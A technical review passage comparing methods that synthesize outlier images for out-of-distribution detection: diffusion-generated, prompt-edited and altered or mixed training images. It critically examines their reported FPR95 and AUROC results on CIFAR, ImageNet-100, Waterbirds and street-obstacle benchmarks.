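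Dream-OOD rejected almost every image from iSUN but accepted most from Places365. Both datasets consist largely of scenes, as does LSUN, so a difference in content is unlikely to explain such a gap. House numbers and textures account for almost two thirds of BOOD's gain over Dream-OOD, and nearly all the rest comes from Places365 and LSUN. BOOD and NCIS have almost equal averages, but NCIS is about 32 points better on Places365 and 20 points worse on LSUN. Neither average is a reliable guide to how well the method would do on a new set of images.

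### Steering the generator with a classifier

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, leave the prompt alone and intervene while the image is forming. At each step, they estimate the finished image from the current noisy one and the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

They pass this estimate to a classifier already trained on the known classes and shift the image in the direction that makes it look less familiar. In separate runs, GOOD measures familiarity by the energy score, which it treats as an indication of how unlikely the image is, or by the k-NN distance of the image's features. Neither measure requires training the diffusion model or an image encoder. An ordinary prompt with the class name keeps the result from straying too far.

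Raising the energy makes the whole picture more abstract, with strange colours and materials, while raising the k-NN distance leaves the scene realistic but gives the object unusual fur, posture or surroundings. The steering strength determines how far an image strays from its class. Gao and colleagues mixed images from many strengths instead of looking for the best one, and trained on 23,000 images in total.

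On ImageNet-100, GOOD had an average FPR95 of 17.7%, about half that of NCIS, but most of this lead comes from a new test-time score. This score combines energy with k-NN distance, weighting them by comparing the k-NN distances of the whole test set with those of held-out ID images. With the energy score alone, GOOD's FPR95 was 30.8%. Using only one kind of steering raised that figure to 32.2% or 32.9%, depending on which kind was used.

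A detector that receives one image at a time could not compute those weights. The benchmark also tests each set of outliers separately, so the score can favour k-NN distance for textures, where it works best, and energy for plants and scenes. In use, different kinds of outliers would arrive mixed with each other and with familiar images. The published ablation does not apply the new score to a plain classifier, so it is unclear how much of the final result depends on the synthetic outliers.

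On CIFAR-100, GOOD had an FPR95 of 19.5%, worse than BOOD or NCIS, though the GOOD paper doesn't compare it with either on this dataset. GOOD's classifier already had an FPR95 of 48.3% without outliers, whereas the plain energy score had 80.2% in Du and colleagues' tests, so the starting points differ greatly. Image size mattered here too, as GOOD did better with a diffusion model that generates images 128 pixels wide than with one that generates them at 512 pixels, which gave an FPR95 of 25.7%.

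### Stopping before the pixels

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) skips the decoder and trains on the latents. Its method, outlier-aware learning (OAL), uses only 300 of them. OAL samples isolated features from a vision transformer, puts them in the prompt, and averages each resulting latent over its channels and rows. A latent for a 512-by-512-pixel image has 16,384 numbers, and the averaging leaves 64, one for each column, so very little information about the picture can remain. The transformer's features also were not trained to align with Stable Diffusion's prompts, so they may not correspond to anything near the intended class.

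OAL trains a ResNet-18 to make its features for real images statistically independent of the outliers. The network also learns to copy the larger transformer's outputs and features, which is called knowledge distillation. On CIFAR-100, OAL's average FPR95 was 51.3%, compared with 55.8% for the energy score on a plain classifier. Distillation alone gave 51.5%, and outliers alone gave 55.9%. The outliers therefore contributed almost nothing on average, although the best of three runs reached 47.0%.

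OAL's comparison with Dream-OOD is also misleading, because the plain classifier in OAL's own experiments already had a lower FPR95 than Dream-OOD. On house numbers, FPR95 was 38.5% for the plain classifier, 42.3% for OAL and 58.8% for Dream-OOD. On Places365, the figures were 44.6%, 41.1% and 70.9%. On CIFAR-10, OAL did better than the energy score on all six test sets, with an average FPR95 of 17.9% compared with 23.2%. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, and the gains on the two sets of near-OOD images were 3.2 and 0.8 points.

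### Results on larger photographs

ImageNet-100 is a better test of these methods than CIFAR-100, because its photographs are large enough that the generated images need much less shrinking. The gains there are smaller but more consistent:

| Method | What it changes | What it trains or fits before generating | FPR95 on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | Features of isolated images | Image encoder | 38.8 |
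| BOOD | Features near a decision boundary | Image encoder | 35.4 |
| NCIS | Vectors fitted to each image through the diffusion model | Those vectors and a model of the classes | 33.9 |
| GOOD, energy score | The image during denoising | Only the ordinary classifier | 30.8 |
| OAL | Features of isolated images, left as latents | Vision transformer | Not tested |

BOOD's lead over Dream-OOD falls from 29.6 points on CIFAR-100 to 3.4, and BOOD does slightly worse on one of the two sets of scenes. NCIS improves on Dream-OOD on all four test sets, by between 1.5 and 9.2 points. These differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but each paper copied the figures for earlier methods, and training schedules differed. For example, NCIS used 20 passes through the data to train its ImageNet-100 classifier, while Dream-OOD used 100.

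Diffusion-based methods still detect textures poorly. Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS accepted between 45% and 54% of the texture images as in-distribution, while the k-NN distance on a plain classifier accepted 12.9% and NPOS accepted 9.0%. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because Stable Diffusion rarely generates images with similar features. A stronger classifier may be a simpler remedy. When Doorenbos and colleagues replaced the ResNet-34 with ConvNeXt, a newer network, NCIS's FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 18.1% on textures and from 34.9% to 22.2% on average. They did not report ConvNeXt's results without synthetic outliers, so the improvement may come mostly from the network.

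The boundary-based outliers helped only a little on near-OOD images. Liao and colleagues tested BOOD and Dream-OOD on two harder sets, with ImageNet-100 as the known data. BOOD's average FPR95 was 64.9%, compared with 67.2% for Dream-OOD, so both detectors still mistook about two thirds of the unfamiliar images for known ones.

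## Can outlier images be made from written prompts and by editing photographs?

The most direct way to get an outlier image from a text-to-image model is to prompt it with the name of something outside the known classes, such as a penguin for a detector of road traffic. A person or a language model can supply the name. This method doesn't require training an image encoder or searching a feature space for a vector to decode.

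When they designed Dream-OOD, Du and colleagues argued against using written prompts to generate outliers, because possible outliers are far too numerous to list and the most useful ones, at the edge of a known class, are hard to describe without already knowing what they look like. They also tested the method with 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, generating 100,000 images from the names of the other 900 classes in ImageNet-1K, about 111 per name. A classifier trained on these outliers had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD. The energy score of a classifier trained without outliers reached 89.5%, so adding the outliers made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-100, images generated from class names did help, raising AUROC from 77.1% to 85.9%.

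This test chose names crudely, using the 900 left over whether or not they resembled a known class. Stable Diffusion generated every image from scratch, so the background and style could differ from the training photographs as much as the object did. Later methods choose the names more carefully, and most start from a training photograph.

### Turning a training image into something else

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to argue that training outliers should be both close to the known data and varied. Suppose known inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the unfamiliar test inputs follow one with the same spread centred on 4. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the known inputs and the training outliers. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the boundary is at 2 and the classifier misses 2.3%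 of the test outliers. If they are centred on 8, the boundary moves to 4 and it misses half. Variety matters because unfamiliar inputs can lie in any direction, and a classifier trained with outliers only on the positive side would accept nearly everything on the negative side.

RODEO tries to get both properties by editing training images towards many different descriptions:

1. Find the 1,000 words closest to the class name with Word2Vec, an older model that turns words into vectors. Remove those that CLIP rates as too similar to the class name.
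2. Add phrases for damaged versions of the class, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
3. Add noise to a training image, stopping at a random point in the first 60% of the diffusion process. Then remove the noise while steering the image towards one of the words or phrases, using the gradient of CLIP's similarity between image and text.
4. Discard the result if CLIP still finds it too similar to the original class name.
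5. Train a classifier with one extra class for the outliers, and use its output for that class as the score.

The amount of noise in step 3 determines how much of the original remains. The cut-off in step 1 is the average distance between two ImageNet class names, which seems strict because "nail", the paper's example of a neighbour for "screw", is probably closer than that.

Mirzaei and colleagues mainly wanted a detector that an attacker could not fool with tiny pixel changes, so they also trained the classifier on images with such changes. In their main test, they treated one class at a time as known and the rest of its dataset as outliers. RODEO's AUROC under attack averaged 63.5% over eleven datasets, compared with 31.7% for the next best method. On unaltered images it reached 83.7%, below the 90.1% of the best detector without such protection.

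They then kept the detector and its training fixed and changed only the outliers. These are AUROCs on unaltered images for five of the nine datasets:

| Known data | Edited training images | Real ImageNet photographs | Stable Diffusion, prompt only | Dream-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 62.4 | 58.2 |
| Clothing | 95.6 | 93.0 | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| Industrial products | 61.5 | 64.6 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
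| CT scans of the head | 87.3 | 61.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.6 | 62.7 | 37.1 | 44.1 |

Across all nine datasets, the edited images averaged 84.0% and the images drawn from a prompt alone averaged 60.1%, so starting from a training image seems to matter a lot. Dream-OOD averaged 59.6%, losing its lead over plain prompts here. However, the test is poorly suited to Dream-OOD, because its encoder learns by separating the known classes from one another, and here there was only one.

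The results are less impressive when several classes are known. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes known and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, RODEO had an AUROC of 75.6%. Dropping the protection against attacks raised this to 83.0%. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.0% for a plain classifier using the maximum softmax probability on a similar test, which averaged the scores for CIFAR-100 and one other set of photographs.

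### Painting over the main subject

Names can also help without any generated images. NegLabel, a detector built on CLIP, compares an image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 other words, its negative labels. Its score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\mathrm{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \mathrm{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of known names, $\mathcal{Y}^-$ is the set of negative labels, and sim adds up CLIP's similarities between the image and the names in a set. A higher score means a more familiar image. The weak point is an unfamiliar image that looks much like a known class, because CLIP may place it closer to the known name than to any negative label.

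Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate training images for this case. Their method, SynOOD, takes its prompts from the photographs themselves:

1. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, lists what a training photograph contains apart from its main subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing.
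2. A version of Stable Diffusion made for inpainting, which normally repaints a marked region, adds noise to the whole photograph and rebuilds it with the listed words as the prompt. The panda tends to give way to its surroundings.
3. An ordinary classifier computes the energy score of the result, and the gradient adjusts the starting noise to make the next attempt less familiar. This repeats three times.
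4. CLIP matches each finished image to a negative label. Training then adjusts a small layer after CLIP's image encoder, and separately the vectors of about half the negative labels, to bring images and labels closer together.

As printed, the loss in step 3 would make the image more familiar, so its sign is presumably wrong. In the published examples, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting, and an hourglass against a blue background becomes sky, clouds and vines.

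With ImageNet-1K as the known data and 50,000 synthetic images, SynOOD had an average FPR95 of 14.3%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel. Another method in the comparison, CSP, had already reached 17.5%, although Li and colleagues describe the 11.1-point reduction from NegLabel as the improvement over previous methods. The gain over NegLabel comes almost entirely from two of the four test sets. FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 12.1% on Places365 and from 43.6% to 22.9% on textures, but hardly changed on plants or SUN. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of environments and textures in Places365 and the texture set, but this doesn't explain the contrast very well, because SUN is also a large collection of scenes.

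When SynOOD was trained instead on images that a text-to-image model generated directly from the negative labels, its FPR95 was 21.9%. These images improved detection, but only by about a third as much as the edited photographs did. Du and colleagues' test had suggested that such images might be useless. The results may differ because SynOOD ties each image to a word that CLIP has already learned.

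Although SynOOD aims to make outliers near the boundary, it improves detection less for near-OOD images than for far-OOD images. On a benchmark that separates the two kinds, its FPR95 for far-OOD images was 17.1%, compared with 25.7% for NegLabel. For near-OOD images it was 71.7%, compared with 74.7%. SynOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 77.6%, below the 79% to 82% of several detectors that use no outliers. Li and colleagues point out that those detectors trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet images, while SynOOD used 50,000 of them.

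### Putting strange objects in the street

An object detector needs outliers that have boxes around them and appear in believable scenes. In *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 suggest objects similar in size and use to each known one. For "person", their example answers were a mannequin, a sculpture, scarecrows, a doll and a puppet. Stable Diffusion painted the new object into the old one's box, and a segmentation model found its exact outline. They kept only objects whose features were moderately similar to those of the object replaced, and removed any name that matched a test class. They then trained a small network to separate the features of the new objects from those of the originals, leaving the detector unchanged.

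Such an add-on can only score objects that the detector has found, so it misses a sheep on the road if the detector treats it as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* therefore trains the detector itself to find unfamiliar objects. Its method, SynOE-OD, starts with a list from ChatGPT of 90 things that would look unusual in a street. Most are animals and household items, but the list also includes a helicopter and road debris such as tires and styrofoam.

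The method inserts these objects into photographs from NuImages, a driving dataset, either in place of a known object or on a free stretch of road. It cuts out a square around the chosen spot, has Stable Diffusion paint a random item from the list there, and pastes the square back. Because the result is unpredictable, it then checks each edit with Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. There are three possible outcomes:

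- Grounding DINO finds the new object. The method tightens the box around it and labels it OOD.
- The prompt was "penguin", say, but Stable Diffusion has painted another car over the original. The method restores the label "car" and keeps the image.
- Grounding DINO finds nothing, so the method deletes the box.

Finally, a detector trains on seven known classes, such as cars and pedestrians, plus one class for everything OOD. The training set had 10,702 images and 15,604 labelled outliers.

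The tests use real photographs of obstacles. RoadObstacle and LostAndFound contain debris on the road, and RoadAnomaly contains many animals. FPR95 doesn't count objects that the detector never found, so the results are given as average precision (AP), which also penalises missed objects and badly placed boxes. Higher AP is better. The last column gives the mean AP on the known classes and, in brackets, the score of the same detector trained without outliers.

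| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | Known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.3 | 19.5 | 26.4 | – |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 54.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 | 45.8 (47.2) |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 38.8 (40.4) |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 56.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 49.1 (50.8) |

DINO-DETR is a detector with a fixed list of classes, and ResNet-50 and Swin-L are the smaller and larger networks that compute its features. Without synthetic outliers, the ResNet-50 version had an AP of 12.0% on RoadObstacle, 2.4% on RoadAnomaly and 5.2% on LostAndFound, even when every box it drew counted as OOD. Training with the outliers therefore enabled it to find objects it had been missing. Small objects remain difficult, and on RoadAnomaly the same detector had an AP of 60.9% for large objects and 3.7% for small ones.

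Twenty of the 90 names also occur in the test sets, so the detector might have done well because it trained on the kinds of object it was tested on. When the researchers removed those names and undid the corresponding edits, the ResNet-50 detector's AP fell by 1.5 points on RoadObstacle, 0.2 on RoadAnomaly and 1.5 on LostAndFound. Removing 20 names that occur in none of the test sets lowered its AP by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Grounding DINO's AP fell further on LostAndFound, by 3.6 points without the overlapping names and 4.1 without the others, which suggests that the size of the list mattered more than the overlap. The test does not show that the detector can recognise entirely new kinds of object, because 11 of the 20 overlapping names are animals and dozens of other animals stayed on the list.

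The ResNet-50 detector needs fairly few outliers. When a quarter of the edited images were kept and the rest were restored to their originals, it kept more than 90% of the gain on every test set. Its mean AP on the known classes was then 40.0%, compared with 40.4% without outliers and 38.7% with all of them. AP on RoadObstacle levelled off at about half the outliers, while AP on LostAndFound kept rising, from 29.9% with a quarter of them to 32.2% with the full set.

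Labelling mattered far more than quantity. Tightening the boxes around the outliers, instead of keeping the boxes of the objects they replaced, raised AP on RoadObstacle from 1.3% to 46.9%. Leaving the 20 kinds of overlapping object in the images unlabelled lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%, because an unlabelled object counts as background, which trains the detector to ignore it. Of the 9,952 cars that Stable Diffusion was meant to replace, it redrew 1,307 as cars. Restoring their labels raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

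The results also depend on when training stops. In repeated runs with ResNet-50, AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% after one pass through the data to 27.5% after four, while mean AP on the known classes rose from about 34% to 41%. The main ResNet-50 results are close to those after the second pass.

### When is a name enough?

The street results suggest that a list of outliers can be useful even though, as Du and colleagues point out, nobody can make a complete one. The narrow setting helps, because a driving system mostly needs to notice solid things on or near the road, and 90 names cover a fair range of them. A classifier of ImageNet photographs could be given almost any kind of unfamiliar input, and 900 names did not help there.

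A prompt also has to describe what makes the input unfamiliar. RODEO's AUROC on industrial products was only 61.5%, even though its phrases about cracks, holes and scratches seem well suited to industrial inspection. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from normal products, reached 99.6% on unaltered images, although it had no protection against attacks. "A broken screw" covers many kinds of damage, and a real defect may be a faint mark that no prompt would reproduce. The generator must also draw what the prompt describes in the right style. For chest X-rays, outliers that Stable Diffusion drew from prompts gave an AUROC of 37.1%, which is worse than guessing.

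Editing a photograph solves much of the problem of style, but it can also keep the outliers too close to the original. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes this problem with multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. When such a model is given a known image and asked for outliers, its suggestions stay close to that image, which suits near-OOD detection but fails for far-OOD detection. For far-OOD tasks, the method starts from text alone, generates images of the first suggestions, and shows the model those images instead of the known ones when asking for more.

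## Can training examples be altered or mixed until they are outliers?

Simple edits can turn training images into outliers without a generative model. One way is to disrupt the features that identify an image's class, by turning the image on its side, shuffling its pieces or erasing the object. Another is to blend it with an image from a different class. Both methods need little more than the training images and simple arithmetic, but the result may still belong to a known class.

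### Rotated copies as negatives

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, built rotation into contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images instead of using labels. Each image enters the batch as two lightly altered copies, with different crops or colours for example. The network turns every copy into a vector z of length 1. For copy i, whose partner is i⁺, the usual loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_{i^+}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

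The loss is small when the two partners point in the same direction and all the other vectors in the batch, the negatives, point elsewhere. A smaller constant τ gives more weight to the negatives closest to i.

CSI (contrasting shifted instances) adds strongly transformed copies of each image, usually rotated ones, and treats them as negatives of the original. If τ is 0.2, the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the only other image has a similarity of 0.3, the loss is 0.05. Adding a rotated copy with a similarity of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.50, so most of the training signal then comes from separating the rotated image from the upright one. Another loss trains the network to predict the rotation. At test time, an image counts as familiar if its vector points the same way as a training image's and is long before scaling. Salehi and colleagues explain that contrastive training tends to lengthen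 the vectors of ID images.

CSI did well when only one class was known. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) lists its average AUROC as 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 89.6% on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. A network trained only to predict rotations scored 91.3% and 84.1%.

It did less well when all the classes were known. In *ARES*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) report that its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.6%, better than maximum softmax probability (57.7%) but worse than VOS (32.3%). On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 69.5%, below the 73.5% of maximum softmax probability.

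### When a rotated object is still ordinary

Lunardi and colleagues also trained on rotated images, taking each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the known one and the other nine as test outliers. Their loss pulls all images of the known class together, pushes them away from the rotated copies, and keeps the rotated copies apart from one another. When they treated all rotated copies as a single class instead, mean AUROC fell from 93.4% to 86.5%, and AUROC for birds fell from 91.4% to 65.6%.

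They then replaced the rotated copies with 300,000 real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, keeping the loss the same. These are the AUROCs for each known class:

| Training outliers | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copies | 89.7 | 98.4 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
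| Real photographs | 97.6 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 |

Lunardi and colleagues attribute the result for planes to mistaken OOD generation. Photographs show planes climbing, banking or seen from below, so a rotated image often still looks like an ordinary photograph of a plane, and the loss pushes apart images that belong together. The ordinary contrastive loss, which does not pull all the planes together, did slightly better on them, with 90.8%. The new loss beat it on eight of the other nine classes.

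They offer the same explanation for cars, but the AUROC there is 98.4%, so there is little harm to explain. Cats gained even more from real outliers than planes did, although few photographs show a cat upside down. Invalid rotations therefore cannot account for the whole gap. The real outliers probably include many other animals, which a cat detector has to reject and which don't look like rotated cats. CIFAR-10 and these outliers were also both drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their styles match unusually well.

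### Breaking only the pixels that decide the class

Rotating a photograph also rotates its background, so a network can learn to reject the rotated image based on the background alone. This is a problem when the background predicts the class. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, about 90% of the water birds in the training set appear over water and about 90% of the land birds over land. A classifier can rely on the landscape, and may then classify a picture of an empty lake as a water bird with high confidence.

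Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, calls such images spurious OOD, because they keep the familiar surroundings and lack the object. Earlier methods called Kirby and BackMix removed the object by painting background over it. Regmi's method, ASCOOD, finds and damages the important pixels with the classifier itself:

1. Compute the gradient G of the true class's output with respect to every pixel value. A large entry means that a small change in that pixel would change the output a lot.
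2. Keep the largest entries, typically the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
3. Add the result to the image, multiplied by a step size α, to get x′ = x + αG.
4. Train the classifier to label x correctly and to give every class the same probability on x′.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and the class output is 3 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second. The gradient is (3, 0.1). With α = 2, and without the masking in step 2, the image becomes (7, 1.2), so the first pixel changes greatly and the second hardly at all. The output rises from 3.1 to 21.1. Subtracting the gradient would change the first pixel just as much, but the output would fall to −14.9, making the classifier less confident in the class. Regmi adds the gradient because doing so produces an outlier that the classifier is wrongly confident about.

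ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a constant σ. Every vector with m entries then has length $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, so the network cannot become more confident by lengthening its feature vectors.

The tests cover three kinds of unfamiliar input. For spurious OOD, the known data are Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of faces that the classifier sorts by whether the hair is grey. Grey hair is associated with men in the training set, and the outliers are bald men. The fine-grained tests hold out some models of aircraft and cars, and the conventional ones use plainly different images. These are the FPR95s:

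| Known data | Test outliers | Plain softmax | Real outliers | Best competing method | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landscapes without birds | 60.4 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 11.4 |
| CelebA | Bald men | 56.0 | 100.0 | 50.4 | 42.6 |
| 90 aircraft models | 10 other models | 63.8 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
| 150 car models | 46 other models | 58.2 | 60.3 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five conventional sets | 29.9 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 7.7 |
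| CIFAR-100 | Five conventional sets | 57.5 | 46.8 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Three conventional sets | 41.2 | – | 31.0 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on the known classes was 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the plain classifier's on cars and aircraft, and within about 0.6 points of it elsewhere. The lead over competing methods is large on Waterbirds but small on the fine-grained tests. On aircraft, the lead is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which is 5.4 points.

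The results in the real-outliers column come from outlier exposure and depend on which images Regmi chose. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Regmi used photographs of cars, which contain neither the landscapes nor the faces that mislead the classifier.

On ImageNet-100, most of ASCOOD's lead over Dream-OOD comes from textures, where ASCOOD's FPR95 was 25.2% and Dream-OOD's was 60.7%. Dream-OOD did better on plants, and the two had almost equal AUROCs, 83.9% and 83.3%, on a set of near-OOD images.

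### Shuffling or adding the gradient?

The name ASCOOD covers several ways of altering an image. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, an earlier version of the work, lists the alteration behind each result. Waterbirds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet-100 used gradient addition. CIFAR-100 used shuffling of the pixels with the largest gradients, CIFAR-10 used shuffling of random pixels, and CelebA used Gaussian noise. The ablations show how much the choice matters, again in FPR95:

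| Alteration | Cars | Aircraft | Waterbirds | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the gradient | 40.8 | 47.9 | 11.4 | 39.2 |
| Subtracting the gradient | 60.2 | 50.2 | – | – |
| Shuffling the deciding pixels | 63.8 | 48.0 | 13.2 | 29.9 |
| Shuffling random pixels | – | – | 19.5 | 34.2 |
| Shuffling all pixels | – | – | 45.2 | 36.6 |
| Adding Gaussian noise | – | – | 36.5 | 42.6 |

The Waterbirds results are good evidence for leaving the surroundings unaltered. FPR95 was 13.2% when Regmi shuffled only the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, and it rose steadily to 45.2% as the shuffling was extended to the whole image.

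Adding the gradient worked clearly better on cars, where shuffling did worse than plain softmax. On aircraft, the three alterations had similar FPR95s, but AUROC was 89.8% with addition and about 84% with the others. Shuffling was better on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on CIFAR-10, where its FPR95 was 7.7% compared with 9.3% for addition. Regmi suggests that gradients are a poor guide on CIFAR-100 because the classifier is only about 77% accurate, but that may not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since accuracy there is 95%.

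The step size, α, casts doubt on whether the fine-grained results come from destroying the object in the image. On Waterbirds, α started at 300 and fell to 30 during training, and a fixed α of 10 raised FPR95 to 35.7% because the outliers were too close to the originals. On cars and aircraft, α was 0.1. Unless the gradients there were hundreds of times larger, the altered images must have looked almost the same as the originals, with every part of the car or plane intact. Training on them may still help, perhaps by discouraging the network from relying on tiny details.

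Standardising the features also accounts for part of the improvement. With raw features and the same outliers, FPR95 was 54.9% on cars and 55.2% on aircraft. On CIFAR-100, scaling the features to length 1 instead gave 40.8%. The final detectors also used different post-hoc scores for different benchmarks, with settings tuned on validation outliers, so the main table does not isolate the effect of the synthetic images.

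### Blending two classes

Mixing takes two training images and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and averages them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the labels written as probabilities. With the classes cat, dog and horse, the label for a cat is (1, 0, 0) and the label for a dog is (0, 1, 0). An equal blend of the two examples gets the target (½, ½, 0). Mixing for data augmentation usually uses this target, which trains the classifier to assign the blend a probability of ½ for cat and ½ for dog.

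The same blend serves as an outlier if its target is uniform, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), instead of half-and-half. The difference between the two targets' top probabilities grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, the top probability is still 0.5 in the half-and-half target but 0.1 in the uniform one.

The uniform target makes sense only if neither class is recognizable in the blended image. At λ = 0.95, the image is an ordinary cat with a faint shadow, so the classifier should not be trained to be unsure about it. A blend of two cat images may also still look like a cat.

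Pasting covers part of one image with a rectangle from another instead of averaging the two, and λ is the share of the first image that remains visible. If a square from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph, the mixed label is (¾, ¼, 0). But the square may contain only grass. The image then shows a partly hidden cat and no dog, so the uniform target would again be wrong.

MixOE blends known images with real outliers instead of with each other, and lowers the target confidence in proportion to the outlier's share. In Regmi's comparison, it reduced FPR95 on unseen car models from 60.3% with unmixed outliers to 42.0%. But it raised FPR95 from 56.8% to 70.6% on aircraft, and from 19.5% to 52.1% on CIFAR-10. Pixel mixing also did poorly as a source of outliers for object detectors. The same mixing formula can average feature vectors, including those of sentences.

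### Are outliers near the data too tame?

Jung and colleagues argue that rotation, VOS and NPOS all produce outliers too close to the training data to represent real ones. Their method, ARES, tries to sample from a wider region:

1. Blend each training image with a fractal, a computer-generated pattern with detail at every scale, and keep the original label. Rotations and other changes may be added.
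2. Compute the features of these images and mix random pairs of them.
3. Fit a single Gaussian to all the mixed features, regardless of class, and use the 128 least likely of 10,000 samples as outliers.
4. Train the network to classify the fractal blends correctly and to keep their energies apart from those of the outliers.

(The printed decision rule accepts inputs with high energy, the reverse of the usual convention. The measure of separation in step 4 is the same whichever group has the higher energy.)

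A weighted average of two features lies between them, so step 2 cannot move features outward, although Jung and colleagues call it an expansion. They draw λ from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, for which λ² + (1 − λ)² averages 0.6. If the pairs are independent, the mixed features have 0.6 times the covariance of the originals, so the cloud is 77% as wide. Mixing fills the gaps between classes, and any outward movement has to come from the fractals and from sampling the edge of the Gaussian.

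With CIFAR-10 as the known data, ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.6%, compared with 32.3% for VOS, 19.2% for NPOS and 9.0% for Dream-OOD. On CIFAR-100 it had 38.1%, and Dream-OOD was next with 42.4%. ARES was trained for 500 passes through the data, and most of the other methods for 100. With 100 passes, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.5%, still lower than NPOS's.

The ablation gives little support to the argument about distance. On the one set of test scenes it uses, the full method had an FPR95 of 6.0%, compared with 7.1% without feature mixing and 6.8% when the outliers were picked at random. These differences are smaller than the variation in the full method's own result on that set, which ranges from 4.8% to 6.1% across the paper's tables.

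Leaving out the fractals gave 11.3%, worse than the 8.4% VOS reached on the same scenes with its nearby outliers. The fractals therefore seem to provide most of the benefit. The classifier also learns its classes from the fractal blends, so they may help simply as varied training data.

All five of ARES's test sets also differ plainly from the known classes, and distant outliers may be enough for tests like these. They may not be enough when test images keep most of the original picture, as in Regmi's Waterbirds tests, where the best results came from outliers that also kept most of it.

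### What kind of novelty can an altered image imitate?

Altering training examples works best when the unfamiliar input is a damaged or incomplete version of something known. For example, a Waterbirds photograph with the bird destroyed is very close to the birdless landscapes used in the test.

Altering training examples also suits industrial defect detection. Lunardi and colleagues cut patches from images of normal products, pasted them elsewhere and smoothed the edges to imitate flaws. This gave an average AUROC of 95.0% over 15 kinds of product and material, with 96.7% for screws but only 75.2% for carpet. Making the flaws with a diffusion model and training on small crops raised the average to 99.2%. PatchCore, which needs no synthetic flaws, had 99.0%.

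Rearranging or averaging training images cannot add a part, colour or texture that none of them contains, so a blend of a horse and a dog has no zebra stripes. A classifier may still reject a zebra, because it can learn to be unsure without having seen anything similar, but success on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence of success on another. ASCOOD's CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 1.9% of iSUN scenes and 54.3% of Places365 scenes. The gap was even wider for Dream-OOD, and differences in image processing may again explain part of it.

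Using real images as outliers does not guarantee better detection. With TinyImageNet photographs in place of altered images, the FPR95 on Places365 was 66.1%. For a detector for small grey images of clothing, Lunardi and colleagues got an AUROC of 96.2% with real photographs as outliers and 96.8% with rotated clothing images.

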